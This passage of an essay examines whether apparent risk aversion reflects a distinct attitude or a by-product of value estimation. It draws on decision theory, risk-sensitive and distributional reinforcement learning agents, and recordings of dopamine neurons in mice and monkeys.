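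Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, did something similar with chatbots. Usually, a reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and further training makes the language model produce responses that score well on average. Liu and colleagues instead maximise the average score of the worst fraction α of responses to each prompt, and make α an input that users can change. Adjusting some of the model's parameters according to α controlled its caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt. The risk comes from the model's random choice of words, and the model learns a threshold for its worst responses instead of the whole distribution.

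Other agents change the setting themselves. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) describes one navigation agent that adjusts its CVaR fraction according to the spread of its worst predicted returns, and another that becomes more cautious as obstacles get closer. Neither agent has to relearn its return distribution to do this.

Abdin (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, measured what an agent gives up by being cautious. His simulated spacecraft has 25 days to inspect some of five orbiting targets, each worth between 1 and 4 units. Inspecting a target in a high-risk state yields its value plus 2.5 units with probability 0.85 and −8 otherwise. A target worth 2.5 therefore yields 5 or −8, an average of 3.05, which is more than the 2.5 it would yield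 if it were safe.

The planner is a QR-DQN agent that scores each inspection by its average return minus a multiple of its variance. With a multiple of 0.1, the risky inspection scores only about 0.9 and the safe one still scores 2.5. Abdin trained planners with three multiples and tested them on the same 4,000 missions:

| Weight on variance | Average return | Variance of return | Missions ending in a loss |
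|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 10.0% |
| 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.5% |

The most cautious planner's average return was about a quarter lower, and its missions ended in a loss about 40% less often. Its rule isn't a distortion risk measure, and it penalises unusually good returns as well as bad ones. That matters less than it might in these missions, because only failed inspections bring negative returns.

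### What follows if the reward stays fixed

Abdin's planners share a reward function and an environment but choose differently. Reward and accurate predictions therefore don't fully determine what an agent does, which supports Buchak's claim that something else must help determine it. The result also counts against the realist version of the orthodox view for agents like these, because nothing in the cautious planner makes it value the tenth unit of return less than the first.

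The further ingredient could still be among the agent's ends. Choi and colleagues compared their robot with one that maximises the plain average but takes the size of the collision penalty as an input. Users can change that penalty while the robot is running, just as they can change the risk setting. Yet the penalty is part of the reward function, where Sripada locates an agent's ends. If ends can be adjustable too, a risk setting could be adjustable and still be one of the agent's ends.

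Agents that adjust their own level of caution provide somewhat better evidence for Buchak's view. A navigation agent that is more cautious near obstacles than in open space uses caution as a tactic. But someone who wanted safety for its own sake would also take more care near obstacles. And because designers built caution into these agents as a separate rule, the agents show only that caution can work that way, not whether Bob's does.

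### Whether the attitude is a desire after all

Buchak writes that the risk function is neither a belief about how much risk to tolerate nor a desire for more or less of it, which would make it a third kind of attitude. Stefánsson and Bradley deny that there is such an attitude, since they count caution as a desire about chances.

Suppose that an agent wants each unit of return equally but would swap the 11/0 gamble for less than 5. On Stefánsson and Bradley's view, the agent must then value an 11 won by luck less than an ordinary 11, or a 0 after a lost gamble less than an ordinary 0. On Buchak's view, the agent values an 11 the same however it comes, but values the gamble at less than the average of its outcomes. The disagreement is about whether the agent still cares, after the gamble is over, that it was a gamble. An agent that chooses by CVaR does not care about this. When it wins, it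 learns from the reward of 11 exactly as it would from any other 11.

Both sides have difficulty with unknown chances. On the chance view, an agent that values every unit equally and refuses the fair coin must, oddly, still prefer the mystery coin to the sure 5. Buchak's theory avoids this, because the agent is equally confident of winning with either coin and, with the squaring function, values both at 2.75. But many people prefer the fair coin, and her theory doesn't explain why, because it gives each person a single probability for each event.

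### Whether this is good means-end reasoning

Ahmed objects that the preferences Buchak defends violate a plausible rule. If someone would weakly prefer one option to another whatever they learned about some question, and would strictly prefer it on at least one answer, they should prefer it now. In the Allais lotteries, the question can be whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. If it isn't, A and B pay the same, and so do C and D. If it is, A and C become the same gamble, while B and D become the same certain $1 million. Someone who would then choose the gamble should therefore prefer A to B and C to D, and someone who would choose the million should have the opposite preference in both pairs. People with the Allais preferences do neither, because they prefer B to A but C to D.

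Ahmed reports that Buchak accepts the rule only when the answers settle everything that matters, which here means naming the exact ticket. Ticket 1 favours D and tickets 2 to 11 favour C, so this narrower rule doesn't decide between them. Ahmed replies with another case. If someone prefers lottery ticket X to ticket Y, it seems obvious that they should also prefer "X on heads, Z on tails" to "Y on heads, Z on tails", whatever Z is. Yet Buchak's theory permits the opposite preference.

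Ahmed's example is persuasive, but it has the same structure as the choice between C and D, where X is the gamble, Y is the certain million and Z is another million. Many people who find the general principle obvious reject it in that case, so the example doesn't settle which judgement they should give up.

In *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, Thalos (2017) makes the more radical criticism that maximising an average does not amount to choosing good means. She extends this criticism to Buchak's theory, which also reduces each option to a single number. In her example, a player has $500 and each of two games costs $500 to play. The first pays $1,000 or $9,000, each with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. The second pays $600 with probability 0.6 and $1,600 with probability 0.4. Both pay $1,000 on average, but the player loses the whole stake 80% of the time in the first game and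 always makes a profit in the second. If all the amounts were a thousand times smaller, the player could play either game 1,000 times and would probably come close to doubling the money. Thalos concludes that the first game is a good instrument for making money only when the player can play it often. She compares playing it once to driving in a screw with a hammer, which may work but may also ruin the job.

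This is a good argument against the claim that means-end reasoning simply is averaging. It is weaker against Buchak, whose squaring function gives the first game a value of $120 and the second a value of $760. Thalos also objects that a theory of means should consider how each choice combines with the agent's other choices. Buchak's formula doesn't do this by itself, though one can apply it to a whole series of gambles at once.

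### A hundred gambles

Repetition is also the basis of a familiar argument for averaging. If an agent plays the 11/0 gamble 100 times, it needs 46 wins to beat 100 sure fives, since 46 × 11 is 506. If the plays are independent, it wins at least 46 times in about 82% of cases. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of plays:

| Plays | Chance that the total beats the sure fives | Average return per play, in the worst half of cases |
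|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 62% | 4.15 |
| 100 | 82% | 5.06 |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 5.36 |

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance to win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused but said he would take 100 such bets. Samuelson argued that this was inconsistent. If someone maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series might reach, they must refuse the series too.

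Thalos objects that Samuelson's proof assumes the colleague could stop after any bet, when he may have meant to commit to all 100. But the result doesn't need that assumption. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, the last one lowers expected utility, so 100 bets are worse than 99. By the same reasoning, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. For example, an agent with exponential utility and an α of 0.1 values the 11/0 gamble at about 4.06 however much it already has. It therefore values 100 gambles at about 406 and takes the 500 instead. The square-root agent can consistently accept the series because it becomes less cautious as its total grows.

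Samuelson was right about expected utility, but Thalos has a good case that the colleague reasoned well. On Buchak's theory, the colleague can keep the same attitude to risk throughout. An agent that ranks options by the worst half of cases refuses a single gamble, which scores 0 against 5 for refusing, but accepts a package of 100, which scores about 506 against 500. The squaring function also favours the package, at about 519. Such an agent has to commit to the package in advance, because at the last play it faces a single gamble and would take the 5.

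So the long-run argument gives even a cautious agent a reason to follow the average over a long series, if it cares about the total. The argument does not apply to someone who will face the gamble only once, because that person will receive either 11 or 0, not the average of 5.5, and the 82% is the probability of an event in a series they will not play.

A defender of averaging can reply that everyone makes many risky choices in a lifetime, so each choice belongs to a long series even if the gambles differ. This is a good reply for small, unrelated risks, but it fails when one choice has much larger stakes than the others, when the same misfortune would spoil many gambles at once, or when a loss ends the series. Thalos gives the example of gambling with the lives of one's children, where no later win could make up for a loss.

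Even 100 plays don't remove the risk. The standard deviation, the typical distance between the total and its average, grows from 5.5 for one play to 55 for 100, although it shrinks as a share of the average total. In 18% of cases the agent ends up with less than the 500 it could have had for certain. An agent that cared only about the worst possible total would refuse a series of any length, since it could lose every play. The long-run argument doesn't settle whether an 82% chance of doing better is worth an 18% chance of doing worse, which is again a question about how to trade security against gain.

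## The view that risk attitudes come from how value is estimated

On this view, an apparent attitude to risk is a by-product of how the agent estimates value. An agent that has no preference about risk and always chooses the option with the highest estimated value will take the sure 5 if it estimates the 11/0 gamble at less than 5. A crude approximation can cause such a low estimate, as with the C51 agent whose highest level was 10, but so can ordinary features of learning.

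### Learning more from bad surprises

Suppose an agent has a learning rate of 0.05 when a result is better than it predicted and 0.10 when a result is worse. Let V be its estimate for the gamble. A win raises V by 0.05 × (11 − V), and a loss lowers V by 0.10 × V. Wins and losses are equally common, so V stops drifting when the two steps are the same size:

0.05 × (11 − V) = 0.10 × V

0.55 = 0.15 × V

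V = 3.67

At this point a win raises the estimate by 0.37 and a loss lowers it by the same amount. The sure option always pays 5, so the surprises die out and its estimate settles at 5 whatever the learning rates are. The agent therefore takes the 5, as it does whenever bad surprises move its estimates more than 1.2 times as far as good surprises of the same size.

The figure of 3.67 is an expectile of the gamble, in which a shortfall counts twice as much as a surplus. Weighting the loss by 2 and the win by 1 gives (2 × 0 + 1 × 11) / 3 = 3.67. When the two learning rates are equal, the expectile is the ordinary average.

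Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, made this asymmetry a parameter that a designer can set. Their agent multiplies each positive prediction error by 1 − κ and each negative one by 1 + κ, where κ (kappa) lies between −1 and 1. With κ at 1/3 and an overall learning rate of 0.075, the agent has the two learning rates in the example. As κ approaches 1, its estimate for the gamble falls towards 0, the worst outcome. With κ at −1/3, the estimate settles at 7.33, and the agent is risk-seeking. Neuneier and Mihatsch prove that for each κ exactly one set of values satisfies the agent's equation, and that an agent that stores a separate value for each state and action converges to that set.

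They tried the method on an artificial stock whose price tended to rise but became more likely to crash the higher it went. At each step the agent held either the stock or cash. With κ at 0.9, it bought or kept the stock in only five of the possible situations, and in the worst-case limit it never invested at all. In 10,000 simulated runs from a risky starting price, agents with milder κ settings of 0.2 and 0.4 had fewer losses than the neutral agent and about the same gains.

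For gambles with two outcomes, this agent behaves exactly like one of Buchak's. If the better outcome has probability p, the learner with rates of 0.05 and 0.10 gives it a weight of p / (2 − p), which is a valid risk function. With three outcomes they differ, because an expectile weights a result by whether it lies above or below the estimate, while Buchak's formula weights it by rank. If 0, 5 and 11 are equally likely, the learner's estimate settles at 4, but Buchak's formula with the same risk function gives 3.7.

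An asymmetry can also come from the rewards. Louie (2022), in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*, simulated learners with a single learning rate whose internal response to reward was S-shaped:

U(R) = Rⁿ / (σⁿ + Rⁿ)

The learners chose between a certain 20 and an even chance of 40 or 0. When n is 2 and σ (sigma) is 20, the response to 20 is 0.5 and the response to 40 is 0.8, so the gamble averages 0.4 and the learner avoids it. When σ is 60, the responses are 0.1 and 0.31, so the gamble averages 0.15 and the learner chooses it. Louie then fitted these choices with a model that had unequal learning rates and no curve. The model fitted well, but it recovered unequal rates that the learners didn't have. An apparent bias in learning may therefore really be the curved desire of the orthodox view.

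### Giving up after early bad luck

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, proposed that the habit of repeating successful actions can produce the apparent risk aversion that people and organisations often show and that observers usually attribute to a trait. An agent that underestimates an option stops choosing it, so nothing corrects the estimate, whereas an agent that overestimates an option keeps choosing it and discovers the error. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and would never again sit on any stove, even a cold one.

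Suppose an agent tries the sure option and the gamble once each, then always chooses whichever has the higher average so far. Half of these agents lose their first gamble and never play it again. Others win at first but stop later, when a run of losses brings the gamble's average below 5. In the end, about 87% of all the agents abandon the gamble for good, even though it is better on average and each agent simply averages everything it saw.

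Learners can come to underestimate an option even if they only sample it less after bad results, rather than avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the first average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The option's true average is 0. A first average of 1 shrinks on average to 1/6, because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. If the results have a standard deviation of 1, the final estimates average −0.14, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. With a standard deviation of 5, the final estimates average −0.71. Because learners underestimate an option more when its results vary more, they will tend to favour the steadier of two equally good options, which looks like an attitude to risk.

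Most learners can end up looking cautious even when they allow for sample size, as Bayesian learners do, and believe what the evidence supports. Denrell proves that Bayesian estimates are right on average across learners. But if hopeful learners take larger samples, and both the payoffs and the learners' initial expectations follow normal distributions, most Bayesian learners still finish with estimates below the average they started from, and a minority with higher estimates makes up the difference.

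Denrell cites studies that use the effect to explain why executives take few risks, why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and why bad product reviews last longer than good ones. These explanations don't require anyone to dislike risk.

### Deliberate pessimism where data are thin

Some agents learn from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's past treatments, and cannot try an option to see whether it is as good as it looks. Designers often make such agents pessimistic on purpose.

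Suppose an agent can choose a sure 5 or one of ten gambles, each paying 9 or 0 with even odds, and its records contain one play of each gamble. Each gamble is worth 4.5 on average, less than the sure 5, but at least one almost certainly paid 9 on its recorded play. An agent that values each gamble at its average recorded payoff will value that one at 9, choose it, and get 4.5 on average. This happens because choosing the highest of many estimates tends to select ones that are too high.

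One remedy is to subtract a penalty that shrinks as data accumulate, such as the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number. Each of the ten gambles has a standard deviation of 4.5, so an agent that knows this values a gamble at 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 after a single win and takes the sure 5. The 11/0 gamble has a standard deviation of 5.5. If its results average 5.5 over 100 plays, the agent values it at 5.5 − 0.55 = 4.95 and still takes the sure 5. With the same average over more than 121 plays, the penalty falls below 0.5 and the agent chooses the gamble.

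This caution responds to the agent's ignorance, not to chance in the world, and here it serves only to increase return. But a designer can also produce the same behaviour by giving the agent a preference about uncertainty. *Epistemic Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Eriksson and Dimitrakakis, 2019) treats an agent's response to uncertainty about its model of the world as a preference, expressed as a utility function. A single parameter makes the agent averse to this uncertainty, indifferent to it or drawn to it.

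### Optimism as a way of exploring

An agent that can keep trying has reason to make the opposite adjustment. Upper confidence bound methods add a bonus for unfamiliarity instead of subtracting a penalty. With a bonus of the same size as the penalty above, an agent that has played the 11/0 gamble 100 times values it at about 6.05. If an unfamiliar option is poor, the agent learns this by choosing it, and the bonus shrinks. Optimism therefore protects against the hot stove effect, because experience corrects the errors it causes.

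Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying*, produce a similar boldness without a bonus. Their agent judges a way of choosing by the best result it expects from several tries, given its uncertainty about what the options are worth. In one example with two options, there is a 0.75 probability that the first is worth 1 and the second 0, and a 0.25 probability of the reverse. An agent with one try should always pick the first, for an expected score of 0.75. With two tries, picking the same option again adds nothing, so the agent does best by picking the first option with probability 0.75 on each try, which raises its expected score to 0.81.

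In another example, one option is worth 2 for certain. The other is worth 1 on average, but the agent doesn't know whether it is worth a lot or nothing. If the uncertain option can't be worth more than 2, an agent with two tries never chooses it. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 10, the agent chooses it about 31% of the time despite its lower average, and an observer would call the agent a gambler. But retrying makes the agent bold only about values it doesn't know. Once it knows them, the best policy is again to choose the better option every time, however many tries the score allows. The agent isn't drawn to luck within an option either, because it averages over that luck before comparing options. It would value a familiar 11/0 gamble at 5.5.

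Nishimori and colleagues also tested the idea in games. Their method allows a fractional number of tries. It worked best with 1.2 to 1.4 tries on a set of small Atari-like games, and did worse with more. In Craftax, a survival game that rewards long-range planning, an agent with 1.2 tries reached 11.9% of the maximum reward. Standard agents reached 9.3% without a bonus for varied behaviour, and 11.7% to 11.9% with one. In these larger tests, the agents mostly acted more randomly. Nishimori and colleagues suspect that more purposeful exploration also helped but have not shown it.

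### Optimism that makes itself true

Biased estimates can help even when an agent has finished exploring. In *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bergerot, Romanczuk and Barfuss (2026) studied agents that learn a return distribution and then give extra weight to returns above the average they expect in their current state, or less weight if they are pessimists. These agents choose the higher-valued option more often than the other, but not always.

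Bergerot and colleagues' first task offers two options that each pay 1 or −1. In the poor version, the better option pays 1 with probability 0.3 and the worse one with probability 0.1, so their true averages are −0.4 and −0.8. An agent that gives good results five times the weight of bad ones values them at 0.36 and −0.29. Both values are too high, but they are further apart than the true averages, so the agent picks the better option more often. In the rich version, where the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the same weighting leaves the two values only about 0.1 apart, and giving bad results more weight helps instead. Bergerot and colleagues found that the best weight for good results relative to bad ones was near 5 in the poor version and near 0.2 in the rich one.

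They then put two learners into a Stag Hunt, a game in which each player gains most if both cooperate but loses by cooperating alone. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a lone cooperator gets −2. A defector gets 1 if the other player cooperates and 0 otherwise. If the other player is equally likely to do either, both actions average 0.5, but cooperating is riskier. A risk-neutral agent therefore has no preference between them. An agent that gives good results four times the weight of bad ones values cooperating at 2 and defecting at 0.8, so it cooperates more. If its partner learns in the same way, both end up cooperating and get 3 each time. Two pessimistic agents, which give bad results more weight, end up defecting and get 0.

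The optimists' estimate of 2 was too high when they made it, but their own behaviour changed the odds, and by the end it was too low. Pessimists likewise make their low estimate of cooperation come true. Playing more would not show either pair that its initial bias had been a mistake.

### What more data removes

When the odds are fixed, further plays separate the sources of apparent caution. The table shows how much different agents typically value the 11/0 gamble after a given number of plays. The learner with unequal rates starts from an accurate estimate of 5.5. The unlucky agent lost its first two plays but has to keep playing. The last two agents adjust their averages by the penalty and the bonus described above.

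| Plays | Unequal learning rates | Two early losses | Penalty for thin data | Bonus for exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.51 | 4.40 | 3.76 | 7.24 |
| 100 | 3.67 | 5.39 | 4.95 | 6.05 |
| 1,000 | 3.67 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 5.67 |

The estimates in three of the columns approach 5.5, while the estimate for unequal learning rates moves away from it. Reducing both rates during learning would make that estimate steadier, but it would still settle at 3.67 as long as one rate stayed twice the other.

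An agent that has given up the gamble can make a million further choices without learning anything about it, so its apparent caution may last forever. The way to find out whether it is really cautious is to make it play. By its own standards, such an agent has made a mistake only if it gave up too soon. Taking the 5 after a single loss is sensible with one choice left, but with thousands left, a few more plays would have sacrificed little reward and might have gained many times more.

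An agent that is pessimistic when it has little data does not make this error, and neither does one that is optimistic in order to explore. Each departs from its best guess, toward caution or boldness, as a tactic to get more return, and stops when the reason for doing so is gone.

However, the test cannot rule out a preference when caution fades. An agent of the kind Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe may have a fixed dislike of ignorance and still become less cautious as it learns, because there is less ignorance left to dislike. The fading shows only that the caution was about ignorance. Persistent caution doesn't show that an agent has a preference either, since the C51 agent whose levels stop at 10 undervalues the gamble however often it plays.

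### Whether a lasting bias is a mistake

Unequal learning rates are arguably a mistake because they bias the estimate, which in ordinary value learning is a prediction of average return. The biased learner predicts 3.67 from each play but receives 5.5 on average, so the payoffs it learns from are themselves evidence that its estimate is too low. Sripada's account also holds that learning adjusts estimates to meet a standard, and these estimates fall short of that standard by a third.

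The bias also makes the agent value prospects with the same payoffs and probabilities differently. Suppose one ticket has a one-in-four chance of paying 11. Another pays 11 if two fair coins both land heads, and the agent sees them land one after the other. Without discounting, the agent's estimate settles at 1.57 for the first ticket and 1.22 for the second. The bias lowers the second estimate twice, first by reducing the estimated value of reaching the second toss and then by reducing the weight given to the chance of getting there. An agent that wants only return has no reason to value the tickets differently, and one that wanted safety for its own sake would not obviously have a reason either.

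A defender of the bias can reply that the agent has no internal sign of error. At 3.67 its weighted surprises balance, and no further result will move the estimate for long. Neuneier and Mihatsch describe κ as determining the sense in which the agent's behaviour is optimal, so 3.67 could be the correct value of something other than the average. A later paper with almost the same title, *Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning*, strengthens this reply by showing that applying a utility function to prediction errors in effect transforms both the rewards and the probabilities an agent faces. With suitable functions, agents show recognisably human patterns, such as different attitudes to risk for gains and for losses. If a disposition is stable, affects choice systematically and does not change in response to evidence, it works much like a preference.

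Bergerot and colleagues give the defender another argument by proving that, in a choice between two options, an agent with unequal learning rates ends up with the same values as one that learns the distribution accurately and then reweights it. In the running example, an agent that knows the odds and gives the 11 half the weight of the 0 also arrives at 3.67. Buchak would say that this second agent is pursuing return in its own cautious way, and it is hard to see why the first, which makes the same choices, should count as confused.

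But only the agent with the accurate distribution can use 3.67 to choose and still predict that 100 plays will bring about 550. The agent with unequal learning rates has only the number 3.67, so if it has to plan how much it will have after 100 plays, it will be badly wrong. A shop scale that always reads a little light is just as stable, and further weighing doesn't correct it either, but nobody concludes that the shopkeeper wants to give goods away. There is evidence that the scale is wrong, even though that evidence doesn't change its readings. No evidence of that kind bears on Buchak's risk function, because the function makes no prediction.

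When a learner uses a single number both to predict and to choose, the bias is better described as a mistake about value, though sometimes a useful one. An investor who sets κ at 0.4 to avoid losses, for example, has a preference about risk, and the agent's low estimates serve that preference whether or not the agent has one of its own.

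## What dopamine neurons and risky choices show

A learner whose only estimate for the 11/0 gamble is 3.67 chooses cautiously but predicts badly. A learner can avoid this problem by keeping many estimates, some too low and others too high, that together describe the whole return distribution. Several groups of neuroscientists think mice and monkeys learn this way. Most of their evidence comes from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that helps strengthen or weaken connections between other neurons.

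In the standard theory, dopamine neurons signal prediction errors. They fire faster than their resting rate when a reward is better than predicted, and more slowly when it is worse. Every neuron's error is relative to the same prediction, the average reward.

### The prediction about reversal points

Suppose instead that three neurons learn about the gamble differently. A pessimistic neuron learns twice as much from bad surprises as from good ones, a balanced neuron learns equally from both, and an optimistic neuron learns twice as much from good surprises as from bad ones. Their predictions settle at 3.67, 5.5 and 7.33. If the animal then receives 5, the pessimistic neuron fires faster, because 5 is more than it predicted, and the other two fire more slowly.

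A neuron's reversal point is the reward size at which its response changes from slowing down to speeding up. In the standard theory, all three neurons reverse at 5.5, apart from noise. In the distributional theory, they reverse at different sizes, and neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises have higher reversal points. This link between steepness and reversal point is the more demanding prediction, because neurons could differ for many reasons, few of which would make the two vary together.

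### Recordings from mice

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, using another group's recordings. In one task, six mice received drops of water of random size, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, while 40 dopamine neurons were recorded in the ventral tegmental area, a small region deep in the brain. A 5-microlitre drop raised the firing of 13 neurons significantly above their resting rate and lowered the firing of 10. The neurons' reversal points in half of the trials had a correlation of 0.58 with their reversal points in the other half, so the differences between neurons were not just noise.

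Neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also had higher reversal points. Dabney and colleagues divided each neuron's slope above its reversal point by the sum of its slopes above and below. A neuron with equal slopes scores 0.5. The average score was 0.48, but many neurons scored significantly higher or lower.

Most sessions captured a single neuron, so the variation could have come from differences between mice or between days. But the same pattern appeared within the mouse that contributed the most neurons, where the 5-microlitre drop raised the firing of 6 of 16 neurons and lowered the firing of 5.

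In another task, five mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a drop of fixed size. Under the standard theory, a risk-averse mouse's neurons might respond to the 50% odour at a level less than halfway from their 10% response to their 90% response, but all of them should do so to the same extent. In fact, 10 of 31 neurons responded to the 50% odour significantly more like they did to the 90% odour, and 9 significantly more like they did to the 10% odour. Chance alone would have produced about three such neurons in total. An attitude to risk belonging to the whole animal would shift all its neurons in the same way, so these differences between neurons are not such an attitude.

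Dabney and colleagues also tried to recover the distribution of drop sizes from the neurons. They treated each neuron's reversal point and slope score as an expectile and searched for the distribution that best fitted them all. The result had several peaks in roughly the right places, and the match became much worse when they distorted the slope scores. The calculation pooled neurons from six mice. It shows that such neurons could together carry the distribution, but not that any one mouse's brain reads it.

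### Unequal learning in monkey cortex

The mice had finished learning before the recordings, so their neurons' uneven responses were only indirect evidence of uneven learning. Muller, Butler and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex*, looked for uneven learning more directly in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain involved in learning and decisions.

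They first repeated the earlier tests with two macaques that chose between pictures signalling different chances of a fixed reward. Of 213 neurons in the region, 41 signalled prediction errors. Each chance of reward had two pictures, and a neuron's reversal point for one set predicted its reversal point for the other, with a correlation of 0.41, so the neurons were not just responding to particular images. Slope scores also predicted reversal points with a correlation of 0.41, and so accounted for about a sixth of their variation.

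In a separate experiment, two monkeys had to keep learning because the pictures changed in value every five to nine trials. Muller and colleagues fitted several models to 94 neurons and tested each model on trials not used to fit it. The best model let each neuron respond unequally to good and bad surprises and also learn from them at different rates. A neuron's learning bias in half of the data predicted its bias in the other half, with a correlation of 0.62. This is better evidence for asymmetric learning than uneven firing alone, although the learning rates are still inferred from the same neurons' firing.

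Muller and colleagues found no consistent diversity in two other frontal regions, but this is weak evidence against a distributional code because few neurons there signalled prediction errors. The picture experiment also doesn't show how the monkeys felt about risk. They chose the picture with the higher chance of reward 98% of the time, but the prize was always the same, so they should have done this whether they were cautious or daring.

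### Certain and variable rewards in the striatum

Dopamine neurons send many of their signals to the striatum, a region that helps the brain learn values and select actions. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked whether neurons there distinguish rewards with the same average but a different spread. Mice learned that two odours predicted no water, two predicted 4 microlitres for certain, and two predicted either 2 or 6 microlitres with even odds.

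The team recorded 13,997 neurons in 12 mice. Activity patterns were more alike for two odours that predicted the same distribution of rewards than for one that predicted a certain reward and one that predicted a variable reward. A program that had learned to tell one certain-reward odour from one variable-reward odour could also classify the remaining pair better than chance. The striatum therefore seems to represent the spread of rewards in a way that does not depend on the particular smell.

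However, the signal was fairly small. The direction of activity that separated reward from no reward accounted for about 73% of the variation between types of trial, and the direction that separated certain from variable rewards accounted for about 10%. Lowet and colleagues found the information about variance in the pattern across many neurons. They found fewer individual neurons that tracked variance than they would have expected from responses to smell alone.

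Lowet and colleagues tested whether dopamine builds this pattern by destroying dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice before training. Neurons on the damaged side separated reward from no reward as well as those on the other side, but they separated certain from variable rewards less well. This result fits the distributional theory and is surprising under the standard theory, in which dopamine mainly teaches the average. Lowet and colleagues suggest that information about averages may have reached the damaged side from elsewhere, or that some dopamine neurons survived.

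Their explanation of the code relies on the two main types of neuron in the striatum. D1 neurons strengthen their connections mainly after good surprises, and D2 neurons mainly after bad ones. D1 neurons should therefore come to represent the upper part of the reward distribution, and D2 neurons the lower part. Imaging of 945 D1 neurons and 1,106 D2 neurons agreed with this prediction. The team then used light to switch each type on or off while mice waited for water. The changes in licking matched their model better than models based on several rival codes.

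### Size and delay

An agent that learns only the distribution of discounted returns loses information about when rewards come. With a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 10 in five seconds is worth 5.9, the same as a reward of 5.9 now. With a discount factor of 0.5, the delayed reward is worth 0.3, while the immediate one is still worth 5.9. A brain whose neurons discount at different rates could therefore tell the two rewards apart by comparing the neurons' predictions.

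Sousa (2024) developed this idea into an algorithm that learns the joint distribution of reward size and delay. She and her colleagues tested it on dopamine neurons in mice in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025). They found that the neurons differed in how steeply they discounted delay as well as in how they responded to reward size. The researchers could reconstruct a map of how much reward might come and when from less than half a second of activity after a cue. The supplementary table lists 43 identified neurons from six mice, 17 of them from a single animal, so the map again combines neurons from several brains.

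The map's predictions about timing were also related to when the mice began to prepare for the reward. This suggests the mice use some of the map's information, although knowing when to act is different from liking or disliking risk.

### Neurons with different targets

Dopamine neurons might differ because they serve different parts of the brain. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from 52 of them in mice that always received a reward after a tone. Sixteen neurons responded to the reward, 9 to the tone, 17 to licking and 8 to other movement. Some responded to more than one of these, and 20 responded to none. The neurons' positions in the midbrain did not explain the differences well, but neurons that probably sent signals to the same part of the striatum were more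 alike.

Dopamine neurons that probably reached the outer striatum responded strongly to a reward that the mice could fully predict. In a simulation by Avvisati and colleagues, such neurons underestimated reward, while those that reached the inner striatum estimated it more accurately.

These differences are hard to explain by asymmetric learning alone. In the simplest models, optimistic and pessimistic learners both come to predict a guaranteed reward exactly, as with the sure 5, and stop responding to it. Neurons that keep responding to a guaranteed reward must differ for some other reason, such as a role in movement or uncertainty about exactly when the reward will arrive. Other reasons like these could also explain some of the differences in Dabney's recordings. However, Matias (2025) argues in a conference abstract, *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional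 critic across the striatum*, that some dopamine neurons carry a distributional code to many parts of the striatum at once.

### Rival explanations

The team that first recorded mice in the drop-size task concluded that the animals' dopamine neurons all share one response curve and differ only in how strongly they respond. Dabney and colleagues reanalysed the recordings to see how this conclusion could fit with their own. A shared curve explains 80% of the variance in responses over the first 600 milliseconds after a reward, but only 40% when the first 200 milliseconds are excluded. Excluding them is reasonable because drops of every size cause an initial burst that hides the reversals, but the size of the disagreement between neurons depends on this choice.

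Dabney and colleagues also simulated other ways in which neurons might come to look different. The table compares these with the recordings.

| Explanation | Do reversal points differ reliably? | Do steeper responses to good surprises go with higher reversal points? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prediction, plus noise | No | No |
| A constant bias in each neuron, with responses that level off | They appear to | No, with lower ones |
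| A bias that appears only when reward arrives | Yes | No |
| Unequal learning that happens after the dopamine signal | Yes | No |
| Unequal dopamine responses that drive unequal learning | Yes | Yes |
| The recorded neurons | Yes | Yes |

A brain could learn a distributional code, and so learn about more than the average, even if its dopamine neurons were all alike, as long as the neurons receiving the dopamine signal learned from it unequally. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, a modelling paper, includes a version in which D1 and D2 neurons learn at different rates from a single shared prediction error. The link between slopes and reversal points therefore supports one mechanism for distributional learning, but its absence would not have refuted the general idea.

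Fitting straight lines could also create a false link between neurons' slopes and their reversal points if their responses level off for large surprises. Dabney and colleagues found little sign of levelling off, and the link remained when they fitted curves instead.

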